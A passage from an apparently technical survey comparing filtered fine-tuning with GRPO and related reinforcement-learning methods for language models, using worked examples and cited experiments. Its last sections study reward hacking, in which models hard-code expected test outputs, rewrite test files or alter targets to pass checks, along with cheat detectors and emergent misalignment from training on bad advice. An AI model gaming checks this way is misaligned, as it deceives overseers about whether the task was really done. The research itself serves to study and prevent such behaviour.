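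Their correction divides by the pooled policy to cancel the averaging. The median gain was only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, but the gain was 149% when they skewed the distribution of actions and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. They also showed that the problem disappears if every attempt aims for the one outcome that matters. If each attempt also counts as a success with probability equal to its reward, the method becomes reward-weighted regression.

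Ordinary filtered fine-tuning already meets the first requirement because it tests each output against the prompt that produced it. The averaging problem would return if developers took an answer that failed one prompt and reused it as a solution to another.

### What remains when the text determines the reward

When a language model writes text for a deterministic checker, ε is zero, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall is also zero. A policy conditioned on the best possible return therefore achieves it, provided the old policy sometimes did.

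Two difficulties remain. The best return may be extremely rare, and a model may not be able to learn what made an output good.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a deterministic task of H steps to show how rare high-reward attempts can be. After a good first choice, the rewarding action gives a reward of 1 each time, but the old policy takes it only one time in ten. After a bad first choice, the rewarding action gives 0.5, and the old policy takes it half the time. Most totals are therefore evidence for the bad choice. The exceptions are totals above H/2, and finding one takes on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts, or ten billion for a task of 20 steps. They prove similar results for training on the top few per cent of attempts.

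An experiment confirmed this in a two-dimensional simulation where a moving point earned 1 in a goal area and −1 in a ring around it. The data came from random walks, which nearly always spent longer in the ring than in the goal. Return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return, but they performed well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal. Methods that estimate the value of each step depend less on complete good attempts, because they can combine the good parts of different ones.

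The limits of what a model can learn matter more for ordinary text generation. Suppose the two actions are ways of writing a program. The safe way always scores 0.7, while the ambitious way scores 1.0 in 40% of attempts and otherwise crashes. The score depends only on the program's text. A model that reproduced the kept programs exactly would avoid the mistakes that cause crashes, but one that learned only which approach to use would keep making them.

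| Training data | Average reward if the model learns only the approach | Average reward if it reproduces the kept outputs exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards above 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Rewards above 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| All samples, weighted by reward | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The highest threshold works best when the model fits the filtered data perfectly, but worst when the fit is crude. Real models fall between these extremes. Anything the model can't learn to control acts like luck, even though the environment is deterministic.

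### Noisy graders and unreliable tools

An inconsistent grader, an unreliable tool or a changing website reintroduces real randomness. The form of the reward determines how much harm that randomness does.

Random errors in a pass–fail verdict mainly slow training down. If the grader gets one verdict in ten wrong for each of the two levers that succeed with probability 0.5 and 1, their apparent success rates become 0.5 and 0.9. After one exact round, the model pulls the better lever 64% of the time instead of 67%. The better lever still ranks first because the error rate is the same for both, but a grader whose errors favour one kind of output can reverse the ranking.

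Noise in a graded score is more dangerous because a high threshold selects for it. Suppose the gamble in the two-action example is an output that a language-model judge scores inconsistently, giving it 1.0 in 40% of readings and 0 in the rest. Grading every output five times and averaging the scores before filtering, as ESPER does with returns, makes lucky scores rarer. With a threshold of 0.6, the inconsistent output passes only 9% of the time, and the average reward after one round rises from 0.61 with a single grade to 0.68.

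Averaging doesn't rescue a threshold of 0.9. The reliable output still scores 0.7 and never passes, so whatever survives is still there by luck.

Outside randomness also makes an imperfect fit more harmful. Successful attempts contain both the model's choices and any good luck, and Russo points out that imitation can reproduce only the choices. Suppose a tool times out half the time, and the model succeeds in 10% of those cases and in 90% of the others. Timeouts appear in only 10% of the kept attempts, so the model gets little practice at recovering from them, though it will still face them half the time after training.

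This mismatch loosens Russo's bound on the effect of an imperfect fit from √(Δ/2) to √(M · Δ/2), where M is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a state and how often that state appears in the kept data. In the timeout example M is 5, so for an excess loss Δ of 0.02 nats, the bound rises from 10 to 22 percentage points.

### Graded weights against thresholds in practice

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same sampled conversations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions in three steps, and GPT-4o gave each conversation an overall score from 0 to 10. Their method, ReFit, weights each conversation by this score, while the STaR-GATE baseline fine-tunes only on the highest-scoring ones. The table shows results when the model had to write out its reasoning.

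| Benchmark | Accuracy, graded weights (%) | Accuracy, threshold (%) | GPT-4o score, graded weights | GPT-4o score, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 78.9 | 69.9 | 7.12 | 6.67 |
| MMLU | 71.0 | 60.0 | 5.59 | 5.34 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.0 | 65.5 | 5.84 | 6.01 |
| SciQA | 91.6 | 81.9 | 7.64 | 7.08 |
| CoSQL | 65.0 | 61.7 | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| MathDial | 8.7 | 4.7 | 2.38 | 2.46 |

Graded weights gave higher accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, by at least nine points on three of them. But training optimized the GPT-4o score, and each method scored higher on that measure on three benchmarks. On MMLU, OpenBookQA and CoSQL, the original model scored higher than ReFit. The accuracy gains are useful, but they are weak evidence for the theory, which predicts improvement in the reward used for training.

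The advantage also shrank when the model answered without written reasoning. Accuracy on ARC was 77.3% with graded weights and 79.7% with the threshold, and the two methods were within a point of each other on MMLU and OpenBookQA. These differences were smaller than the standard errors of about three to four points.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that thresholding discards information and adds a setting to tune. Their other method, SWiFt, had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments, but it also gives negative weights to below-average conversations, so ReFit provides a cleaner comparison with thresholding. The simulated user followed a fixed script, so GPT-4o's grading was the main source of outside luck. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the methods compare when luck matters a lot.

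Qin and Springenberg tested a compromise on simulated robots. Their quality-sampled method, SFT(Q), includes an attempt once if its return is in the top 10%, twice if it is in the top 5% and three times if it is in the top 2%. The top 2% therefore makes up 35% of the training data, compared with 20% under a plain top-10% filter.

On three locomotion datasets of mixed quality, this raised scores from 35.1 to 39.3, from 79.0 to 84.9 and from 58.8 to 66.2. Each gain is about the size of the variation between training runs, though all three are in the same direction. On data from expert policies, where the attempts are more alike, it made no difference or lowered the score slightly. The largest gain was in a simulated kitchen with few good examples, where the score rose from 45.6 to 58.2.

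SFT(Q) still discards the bottom 90% of attempts, and it weights the highest returns more heavily than a plain filter does, so it is more vulnerable to luck. In the two-action example, weighting each sample by how many of the two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, it clears would give an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.61 for the 0.5 threshold alone. The robot experiments would not have exposed this weakness, because the standard locomotion tasks are deterministic or nearly so, as Paster and colleagues point out.

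## What the discarded failures would have taught

When the model with three strategies makes 1,000 attempts, the filter discards 452 failures, of which 300 used strategy A, 152 used B and none used C. A produced more than half of the successes but also two thirds of the failures, and filtered fine-tuning never uses the information in those failures.

### What a penalty does

Policy-gradient algorithms usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward for the prompt, so failures get negative weights. Suppose the model has a score for each output and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A step of size η on a sampled output y with weight w changes the score of every output v by

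η · w · (1[v = y] − π(v)),

where 1[v = y] is 1 for the sampled output and 0 for all others. The table shows one large step (η = 1) for a model that gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a common correct answer 30% of the time and a rare correct answer 10% of the time.

| | Wrong | Common correct | Rare correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After reinforcing the common correct answer | 32% | 59% | 9% |
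| After penalizing the wrong answer | 44% | 44% | 12% |

Reinforcing a sampled correct answer makes the wrong answer less likely only because probabilities must sum to 1. Every other output also becomes less likely, including the rare correct answer that was never sampled. Penalizing the wrong answer frees probability for both the common correct answer and the rare one. But the penalty carries no information about which alternatives are correct, so the rare answer would have gained just as much if it had been wrong. The common answer's probability also grows by a larger factor than the rare one's, so penalties do not even out the probabilities of the correct answers.

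With fresh samples and exact averages, training on successes alone, on failures alone or on both would move the model in the same direction on each prompt. A prompt's pass rate and failure rate sum to 1, so the gradient that raises the pass rate is the same as the one that lowers the failure rate.

Failures matter because real batches are finite and training reuses them. *Zero Collapse* (2026) notes that a baseline lets zero-reward samples contribute to a batch's update. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using two equally good methods. Training on successes keeps pushing it towards whichever method happened to appear more often in the batch, and these chance pushes accumulate like the drift from finite samples. Training on failures makes no update because there are no failures, and neither does GRPO, because every reward equals the group's average.

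### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues tested the two halves separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, sampling eight new solutions per problem in each batch. The table shows results on the MATH test set.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
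|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| Both, with successes weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO's pass@1 and kept the original model's pass@256. Training on successes alone lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. Entropy on the test problems fell quickly in the success-only run and stayed close to its original level in the failure-only run, with GRPO in between.

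In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025), Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models and found that the result depends heavily on the model. For comparison, they trained on both kinds of sample using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. As before, training on successes alone reduced entropy, and training on failures alone preserved it. Answers also became shorter with success-only training and longer with failure-only training.

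Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only successes or only failures raised the training reward, but less than training on both. Either kind alone damaged the performance of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. Qwen3-8B-Base stopped reasoning and guessed answers directly when trained only on successes. When trained only on failures, it drifted into garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

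Penalties work well when the model's next most likely choices are good, as they seem to be for a model with extensive mathematical training, but when those choices are poor, penalties don't steer the model toward better ones. Tang and colleagues got the best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving successes half the weight of failures, but they tested only text-based reasoning, and the best ratio may differ for other models.

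Penalties don't always preserve entropy either. If the sampled mistake is unlikely, most of the probability it loses goes to the most likely option. In a model with options at 60%, 30% and 10%, penalizing the last one with the same large step raises the first to 71%. When Tang and colleagues changed the weights of individual tokens, they found that stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, while stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. *BAPO* (2025) likewise found that including more unlikely tokens from failures sped up the loss of entropy and hurt performance.

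Another difficulty is that most of a failed solution may be fine. *ResRL* warns that penalizing wrong answers can suppress content they share with right ones. When training uses both kinds of sample, the successes make that content more likely again. Training only on failures lacks this correction, although a token's probability hardly changes if it is already near 1.

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied how much the failures counted. Giving failures extra weight produced fast early gains, but later the reward declined, pass@100 fell and ordinary GRPO caught up.

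They traced this to the shape of the change in the model's weights. Correct solutions to these problems resemble one another, while failures vary so widely that the specific things the model would learn from each largely cancel out, leaving a general push away from tokens that aren't code. The update then changes the weights along essentially one direction, and there is little left to learn from it.

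Failures become more useful when passes are unreliable. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied checks that can prove an output wrong but can't prove it right, such as an incomplete set of unit tests. They treated the outputs that passed as unlabelled and trained the model only to make the failures less likely. This improved pass@k over their baselines in code, logic and mathematics. With such a check, filtered fine-tuning imitates the doubtful passes and discards the failures, which are the only outputs whose labels are certain.

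### Why old failures are dangerous

All these experiments regularly drew new samples. But a developer who wants to train for a long time on one batch, as in filtered fine-tuning, can't simply give the failures a weight of −1, because the objective may then have no maximum.

The gradient shows how repeatedly penalizing the same failures damages a model. A penalty on output y lowers its score by 1 − π(y) per step, so the push gets stronger as y becomes rarer. If each batch is freshly sampled from the model, the problem corrects itself, because a rare failure seldom appears in the next batch. In a fixed dataset, the same failure appears in every pass, and the model's scores keep changing long after it has stopped making the mistake.

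Le Roux and colleagues solve this with tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which weights a failure by how likely the model still is to produce it.

| Method | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE on old samples | 1 | −1 |
| Importance sampling | π/π₀ | −π/π₀ |
| TOPR | 1 | −min(π/π₀, 1) |

If π₀ gave a wrong answer with probability 0.2 and training has cut this to 0.002, the penalty has a hundredth of its original weight. Capping the weight at 1 prevents failures that have become more likely from dominating the update. Successes keep their full weight even when the model has become unlikely to produce them, so it can relearn a good answer it has almost lost. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that it would have none if failures were given any positive minimum weight.

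The table shows what exact fits to the same 1,000 attempts would do in the three-strategy model.

| Method | A | B | C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 54.7% | 41.6% | 3.6% | 56.0% |
| TOPR | 44.6% | 43.9% | 11.5% | 60.2% |
| REINFORCE on old samples | 0% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 68.3% |

TOPR gains about four and a half times as much from the batch as filtering does. Untapered penalties look even better, but only because no strategy fails more often than it succeeds. If A succeeded 45% of the time instead of 50%, its failures would outweigh its successes and the untapered objective would have no maximum.

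When a deterministic checker grades whole outputs and the model can fit any distribution, TOPR and filtering have the same target, π₊. The failures can then affect only the path training takes and the result when the fit is imperfect.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B, with 16 sampled solutions to each GSM8K problem and 32 to each MATH problem. On GSM8K, untapered REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its outputs no longer contained a readable answer. PPO stopped improving early. It stops penalizing a token once its probability has fallen by a set fraction (20% here), which is safe but limits how much the model can learn from one batch. TOPR kept improving, and using it on successes alone gave stable but substantially lower accuracy. The failures helped most on problems where the model had found few or no correct solutions.

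They then varied the balance between successes and failures by subtracting a constant c from rewards of 1 and −1. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, c = 0.8 gives each success a weight of 0.2 and each failure a weight of −1.8, so successes carry 10% of the total weight. Accuracy peaked when successes carried 10–20% of the weight and dropped markedly once they carried more than half.

By contrast, *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes Asymmetric REINFORCE, which gives successes more weight and failures less, on the grounds that failures drawn from a different policy are not very informative. TOPR's taper already discounts failures that the current model no longer makes, which may be why it can weight the remaining failures so heavily.

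Le Roux and colleagues also tried drawing 64 solutions to each problem, keeping only the first correct one and filling the rest of the batch with failures. Over several rounds on GSM8K, the model trained this way reached 79.6%, versus 75.4% with uniform sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce. All the evidence comes from math problems with checkable answers, and part of TOPR's lead over the other algorithms came from teaching the model to state its answer in the required form.

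### GRPO against success-only training with fresh samples

Discarding the failures should do little harm if the samples are fresh. Xiong and colleagues found this when they compared RAFT++, the clipped version of RAFT, with algorithms that also use failures. At each iteration, they sampled four responses from the current model to each of 1,024 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks. Reinforce-Rej, their variant of REINFORCE, drops every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong.

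| Method | Failures it learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | LLaMA-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Those from prompts with mixed results | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Those from prompts with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO early in training, but its progress slowed around iteration 100 and GRPO eventually overtook it. RAFT++'s entropy had fallen much faster than GRPO's, and the slowdown came once it had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to lost exploration, since a model that varies its answers less finds fewer new solutions. On the LLaMA model, letting tokens gain up to 28% in probability per batch instead of 20% kept entropy steadier and improved the later results, without using any failures.

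Plain REINFORCE used the most failures and did worst. In Xiong and colleagues' ablation on the LLaMA model, dropping prompts with no correct response increased reward by far the most. When all four responses to a prompt fail, REINFORCE penalizes all four, which shifts probability to other outputs, most of which are probably wrong too. GRPO gives these prompts no weight. Xu and colleagues' method has a similar safeguard because it scales each update by the share of responses that the checker did not rule out.

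This probably doesn't fully explain GRPO's lead over REINFORCE. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives zero weight to prompts with no correct response, but that change alone did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. The component tests covered only one model. The main results have no error bars, so the 0.2-point difference on the Qwen model is best read as a tie.

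Learning from failures slows GRPO's loss of entropy but doesn't prevent it. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes entropy collapse as a known issue with GRPO that arises when most tokens with positive weights are ones the model already favours.

### GRPO against one filtered batch

In *Is It RL or Data?* (October 2026), Chaudhry found a much larger gap. The task was to start from a range of integers, apply several filters and transformations, and report a result such as the count or the median. Chaudhry trained adapters on Qwen3-4B-Base with at most 100 problems. Filtered fine-tuning got 192 samples per problem, all drawn from the original model before training. GRPO drew its 19,200 samples from the current model at each of 300 steps. Both methods used the same prompts and checker.

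Chaudhry used 27 trial runs to tune filtered fine-tuning but took GRPO's settings from earlier work, so poor tuning of the baseline probably doesn't explain the result. The "mixed" problems were split about equally between easy, medium and hard for the original model. The "curated" set contained the 73 mixed problems that the original model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. The table gives the accuracy of the most likely answer on 300 test problems, averaged over three runs.

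| Training problems | Filtered fine-tuning (%) | GRPO (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The original model scored 67.3%, so one round of filtered fine-tuning barely improved this measure. Accuracy on random samples rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so learning the answer format could explain the whole gain.

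GRPO's advantage was mostly on hard problems. The original model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, the filtered models 23.3–29.7% and the GRPO models 40.7–58.0%. This is partly because hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 samples that passed the filter, although they made up about a third of the mixed problems. Chaudhry used no quotas and concedes that capping the number of solutions kept per problem might have narrowed the gap.

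Choosing better prompts did not close the gap between filtered fine-tuning and GRPO. GRPO learns only from prompts where some attempts succeed and others fail, and Chaudhry had predicted that giving filtered fine-tuning the same kind of prompts would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, training on the curated set scored 2.7 points lower than training on the full set. That difference is too small to show that curation hurts, since re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could shift accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

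Fresh samples did help. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning on the curated problems, each sampling from the latest model, reached 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. This gain is also not far above the variation between machines, and the three-round version used more training steps and samples.

GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but did not enable it to solve problems that had been out of its reach. On the first 100 test problems, the original model had a pass@64 of 98.0%, the GRPO models 95.7–96.7% and the single-round filtered models 94.0–96.3%. With only 100 problems, these differences are within the margin of error.

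The study covers one synthetic task and one base model. GRPO's answers were longer, and more of them hit the length limit and were marked wrong. GRPO still leads on the test set even if every cut-off answer from the filtered models is counted as correct, but Chaudhry drew no conclusion from a harder set of problems because too many GRPO answers were cut off. Chaudhry planned only the comparison on the curated problems in advance, and in that comparison GRPO had 19,200 samples while the filtered model had 14,016. The other two comparisons used equal numbers of samples, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results.

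### How often the samples are refreshed

The two studies are easier to reconcile when the results are arranged by how often the success-only method drew new samples.

| Success-only method | Batches drawn from the current model | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round (Chaudhry) | 1 | 10.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three rounds (Chaudhry) | 3 | 7.7 |
| RAFT++, LLaMA (Xiong and colleagues) | More than 100 | 0.8 |
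| RAFT++, Qwen (Xiong and colleagues) | More than 100 | 0.2 |

The theory predicts this order, because training on one batch of successes leads only to π₊, whereas success-only training on fresh samples follows the policy gradient. Zhu, Xia and colleagues' result also fits the theory, since their success-only model, trained on fresh samples, scored only 2.2 points below GRPO in pass@1.

The table can't prove that refreshing is the cause, because the studies also differ in other ways. Xiong and colleagues had thousands of times as many problems, which leaves much less opportunity to memorize solutions. Refreshing also isn't always enough, because the Qwen3-8B-Base model that learned to guess was training on fresh successes.

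Chaudhry's experiment also doesn't isolate the value of failures. Besides learning from failures, GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, used a higher learning rate in the curated comparison, and had a steadier supply of hard problems. Separating these effects would require running filtered fine-tuning on the same 100 problems with fresh samples at every step, which Chaudhry didn't have the computing budget to do.

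## What a filter cannot see: cheating and unwanted traits

A filter also changes behaviours that nobody wrote a test for. If cheating helps outputs pass, it is more common in the kept samples than in the original ones, so the model learns to cheat more. This is a form of **reward hacking**, which means earning a reward through a loophole instead of by doing the task.

### How fast an untested behaviour grows

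An exact round multiplies a behaviour's share of attempts by its pass rate divided by the average pass rate. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts at programming problems, for instance by hard-coding the expected test outputs. If cheating attempts pass 90% of the time and honest ones pass 30% of the time, each round triples the odds of cheating.

| Rounds | Attempts that cheat | Pass rate | Attempts that really solve the problem |
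|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 14% | 38% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 32% | 49% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 59% | 65% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 93% | 86% | 2.2% |

After three rounds the pass rate has almost doubled, while the share of real solutions has fallen by more than half.

The table assumes that training changes only how often the model cheats. If the model also gets better at honest work, cheating loses much of its advantage. If the honest pass rate had risen to 80% after the first round, the second round would have raised cheating only from 13.6% to 15.1%. With an exact fit to whole outputs, cheating would stay at 13.6% in every later round, because every attempt, honest or cheating, would pass after the first round.

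Cheating grows fastest on hard problems. If honest attempts pass only 2% of the time, the same 5% share of cheats grows to 70% of the kept samples after one round. On an easy problem where honest attempts pass as often as cheats, the share stays at 5%.

This conflicts with the remedies for neglected hard prompts. If a developer pools the samples from one such hard problem and one such easy problem, cheats make up 9% of the kept data, but if both problems get equal weight, as they do under a quota, the share rises to 38%. A developer who raises the weight of hard prompts therefore needs a more reliable checker.

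Filtering can make a behaviour more common even if the behaviour doesn't cause success. If a confident tone is more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, it becomes more common in the model's output. A trait unrelated to passing keeps its share on average, apart from random drift.

### Why average error rates mislead

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with an unreliable checker and finds a sharp threshold: errors die out if correct outputs pass more often than incorrect ones, and accuracy falls to zero if they pass less often. Filtered fine-tuning has the same threshold when outputs differ only in whether they are correct, because an exact round multiplies the odds of an incorrect output by the pass rate of incorrect outputs divided by that of correct ones.

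But some kinds of incorrect output pass the checker much more often than others. In the programming example, cheating takes over even though the checker accepts every real solution and only 6% of incorrect outputs. That overall rate is low because most incorrect outputs are honest failures, which never pass, while cheats pass at a high rate.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a milder case from programming, where weak tests still separated correct programs from wrong ones on average. The theory predicts that errors will not grow in this case, but 8.82% of the sampled programs earned reward through the gap in the tests, and close to half of those were actually wrong. Three unrelated base models produced the same characteristic wrong programs before any training, so the tests were selecting mistakes the models already made.

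In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained two models with DAPO. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Faults that a model could exploit did more harm, and the amount of harm depended on what came with the exploit.

Rewarding a word also reinforces everything the model tends to write alongside it. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. In another run, the accepted word was "python". The model began writing code it could not run and inventing the output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

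Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-token phrases. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones became rarer and did no damage. In the exact theory, even a rare phrase should become more common, because it always passes. But with 256 outputs per step, the rarest phrases probably appeared too seldom to receive much reward, a form of exploration starvation that benefits the developer.

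The checker's initial error rate predicted little about the results of training. When the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct sum, the model's accuracy levelled off. Accepting errors in only one direction let fewer wrong answers through at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, likewise finds that a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs predicts the direction of training only roughly. Checkers can also become less accurate as the model changes.

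Using a perfect checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. The models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Cheats in a filtered dataset

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed a small number of cheats from a filtered dataset into later reinforcement learning. The model's task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can cheat by rewriting the test to pass everything or by changing the target to a number it can reach. A separate check against the original problem shows exactly when it has cheated.

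OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions. It wasn't told to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. The filter failed to remove them, but it barely increased their share. It kept roughly 97.5% of the samples, so it could multiply that share by at most 1.03.

They then fine-tuned other models on the kept solutions and trained them further with GRPO, rewarding solutions that passed. With GRPO alone, six of eight models had learned to solve the task without cheating. After the fine-tuning, two of those six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, almost never cheated at the start of GRPO, but their cheating rates ended above 96%. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

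Repeated filtering could in principle do the same. If cheats always passed and honest attempts passed half the time, the share of cheats would rise from 1.2% to 96% after 11 exact rounds. But Khalifa and colleagues did not test repeated filtering, and their GRPO runs drew fresh samples throughout.

Two controls suggest that the kept cheats were responsible. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero during the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems without cheating, the best result of any condition. They also trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Each model was slowest to start cheating when 5% of its examples were cheats, and two of the three also levelled off at a lower rate.

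The data also shaped how the models cheated. After fine-tuning and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all its cheats. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from GRPO alone, always changed the target instead. Likelihood training makes the cheat in the samples more likely, and GRPO could then reinforce it.

The theory explains less of what happened on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose over the two stages of training from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models copied expected values from the tests into their programs, a different cheat from rewriting a test file. The exact update describes how the probabilities of outputs to the training prompts change, so it can't predict that a model will carry a general habit of cheating to new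 tasks.

### Detecting cheats before training

A cheat detector is a second filter. If it catches a fraction d of cheats and never flags honest work, the cheats' pass rate in the programming example falls from 0.9 to 0.9 · (1 − d). Cheating stops growing once that rate is no higher than the honest pass rate of 0.3, so the detector has to catch at least two thirds of the cheats. On the hard problem, where the honest pass rate is 2%, it would have to catch 98%.

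Cheats that escape detection keep their advantage. Suppose the detector always catches the obvious cheats, which are four fifths of the total, but never catches the rest, which start at 1% of all attempts. After five exact rounds, the undetected cheats would make up 72% of attempts.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tried to detect cheating in responses whose written reasoning looks normal. Their method, GRIFT, uses the gradient of a response, which is the change to the model's weights that would make the response more likely. The idea is that exploiting a shortcut and working out an answer involve different computations and so produce different gradients, even if the text is similar.

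GRIFT computes these gradients for small adapters in five of the model's layers, compresses them, and sorts the responses into two clusters. An inspector reads 16 responses from each cluster and decides which one represents cheating. GRIFT then scores each response based on its distance from the two cluster centres.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on problems whose prompts leaked the answer in disguise, for example as a problem ID. They stopped training before the model relied entirely on cheating, sampled new responses and kept the correct ones. They then fine-tuned on a subset chosen by GRIFT, by TRACE or at random. TRACE is an earlier detector that cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model already has the answer. The table shows accuracy that did not depend on the leaked answers.

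| Training | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without leaked answers | 48.4 | 36.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with leaked answers, not stopped | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Model at the stopping point | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Then fine-tuned on a random subset | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Then fine-tuned on TRACE's choice | 35.0 | 15.4 |
| Then fine-tuned on GRIFT's choice | 37.1 | 23.3 |

On code, ordinary filtered fine-tuning made the model worse, as the theory predicts when leaked answers help outputs pass the filter. Fine-tuning with GRIFT improved the model, but recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the leaks. In mathematics, 88% of the responses GRIFT chose were genuine solutions, compared with 71% for TRACE, so about one in eight of GRIFT's choices was still a cheat.

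GRIFT also helped on multiple-choice logic problems, where nothing leaked, but a lucky guess could still pass. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.5% with GRIFT and to 48.3% with a random subset.

GRIFT detected cheats less well once they exceeded 90% of responses, so it matters when the filtering is done. Wang and colleagues ran only one round of filtering, too few to show whether the cheats that GRIFT misses would become more common over further rounds.

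### Why deleting some of the cheats may not help

Khalifa and colleagues were able to remove every cheat, but removing only some of them may achieve almost nothing. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested this with a model trained on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and an equal number of harmless examples. Training raised the model's hacking score on new tasks from 20.9 to 63.5, on a scale from 0 to 100. Deleting a quarter of the hacking demonstrations left the score unchanged, but replacing the same quarter with honest answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21 points.

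The maximum-likelihood objective suggests why. Every demonstration on an exploitable task was a cheat both before and after the deletion, so the smaller dataset still taught the model to cheat on such tasks. After the replacement, a quarter of the demonstrations showed honest work. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, nearly 99% of the solutions were already honest, so deleting the cheats left plenty of honest examples of the same task.

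Epifano found the same pattern with **emergent misalignment**, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of a set of general questions.

| Share of the bad advice changed | Misaligned answers after deletion (%) | After replacement with correct advice (%) |
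|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Some of the benefit came from adding good medical advice. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and replacement. Each condition had only three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be due to chance.

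Maximum likelihood explains the model's answers to medical questions, but not its answers to general ones, which did not appear in the data. Explaining why bad medical advice changes answers on other topics requires understanding how networks generalize.

### Honest samples from a model told to cheat

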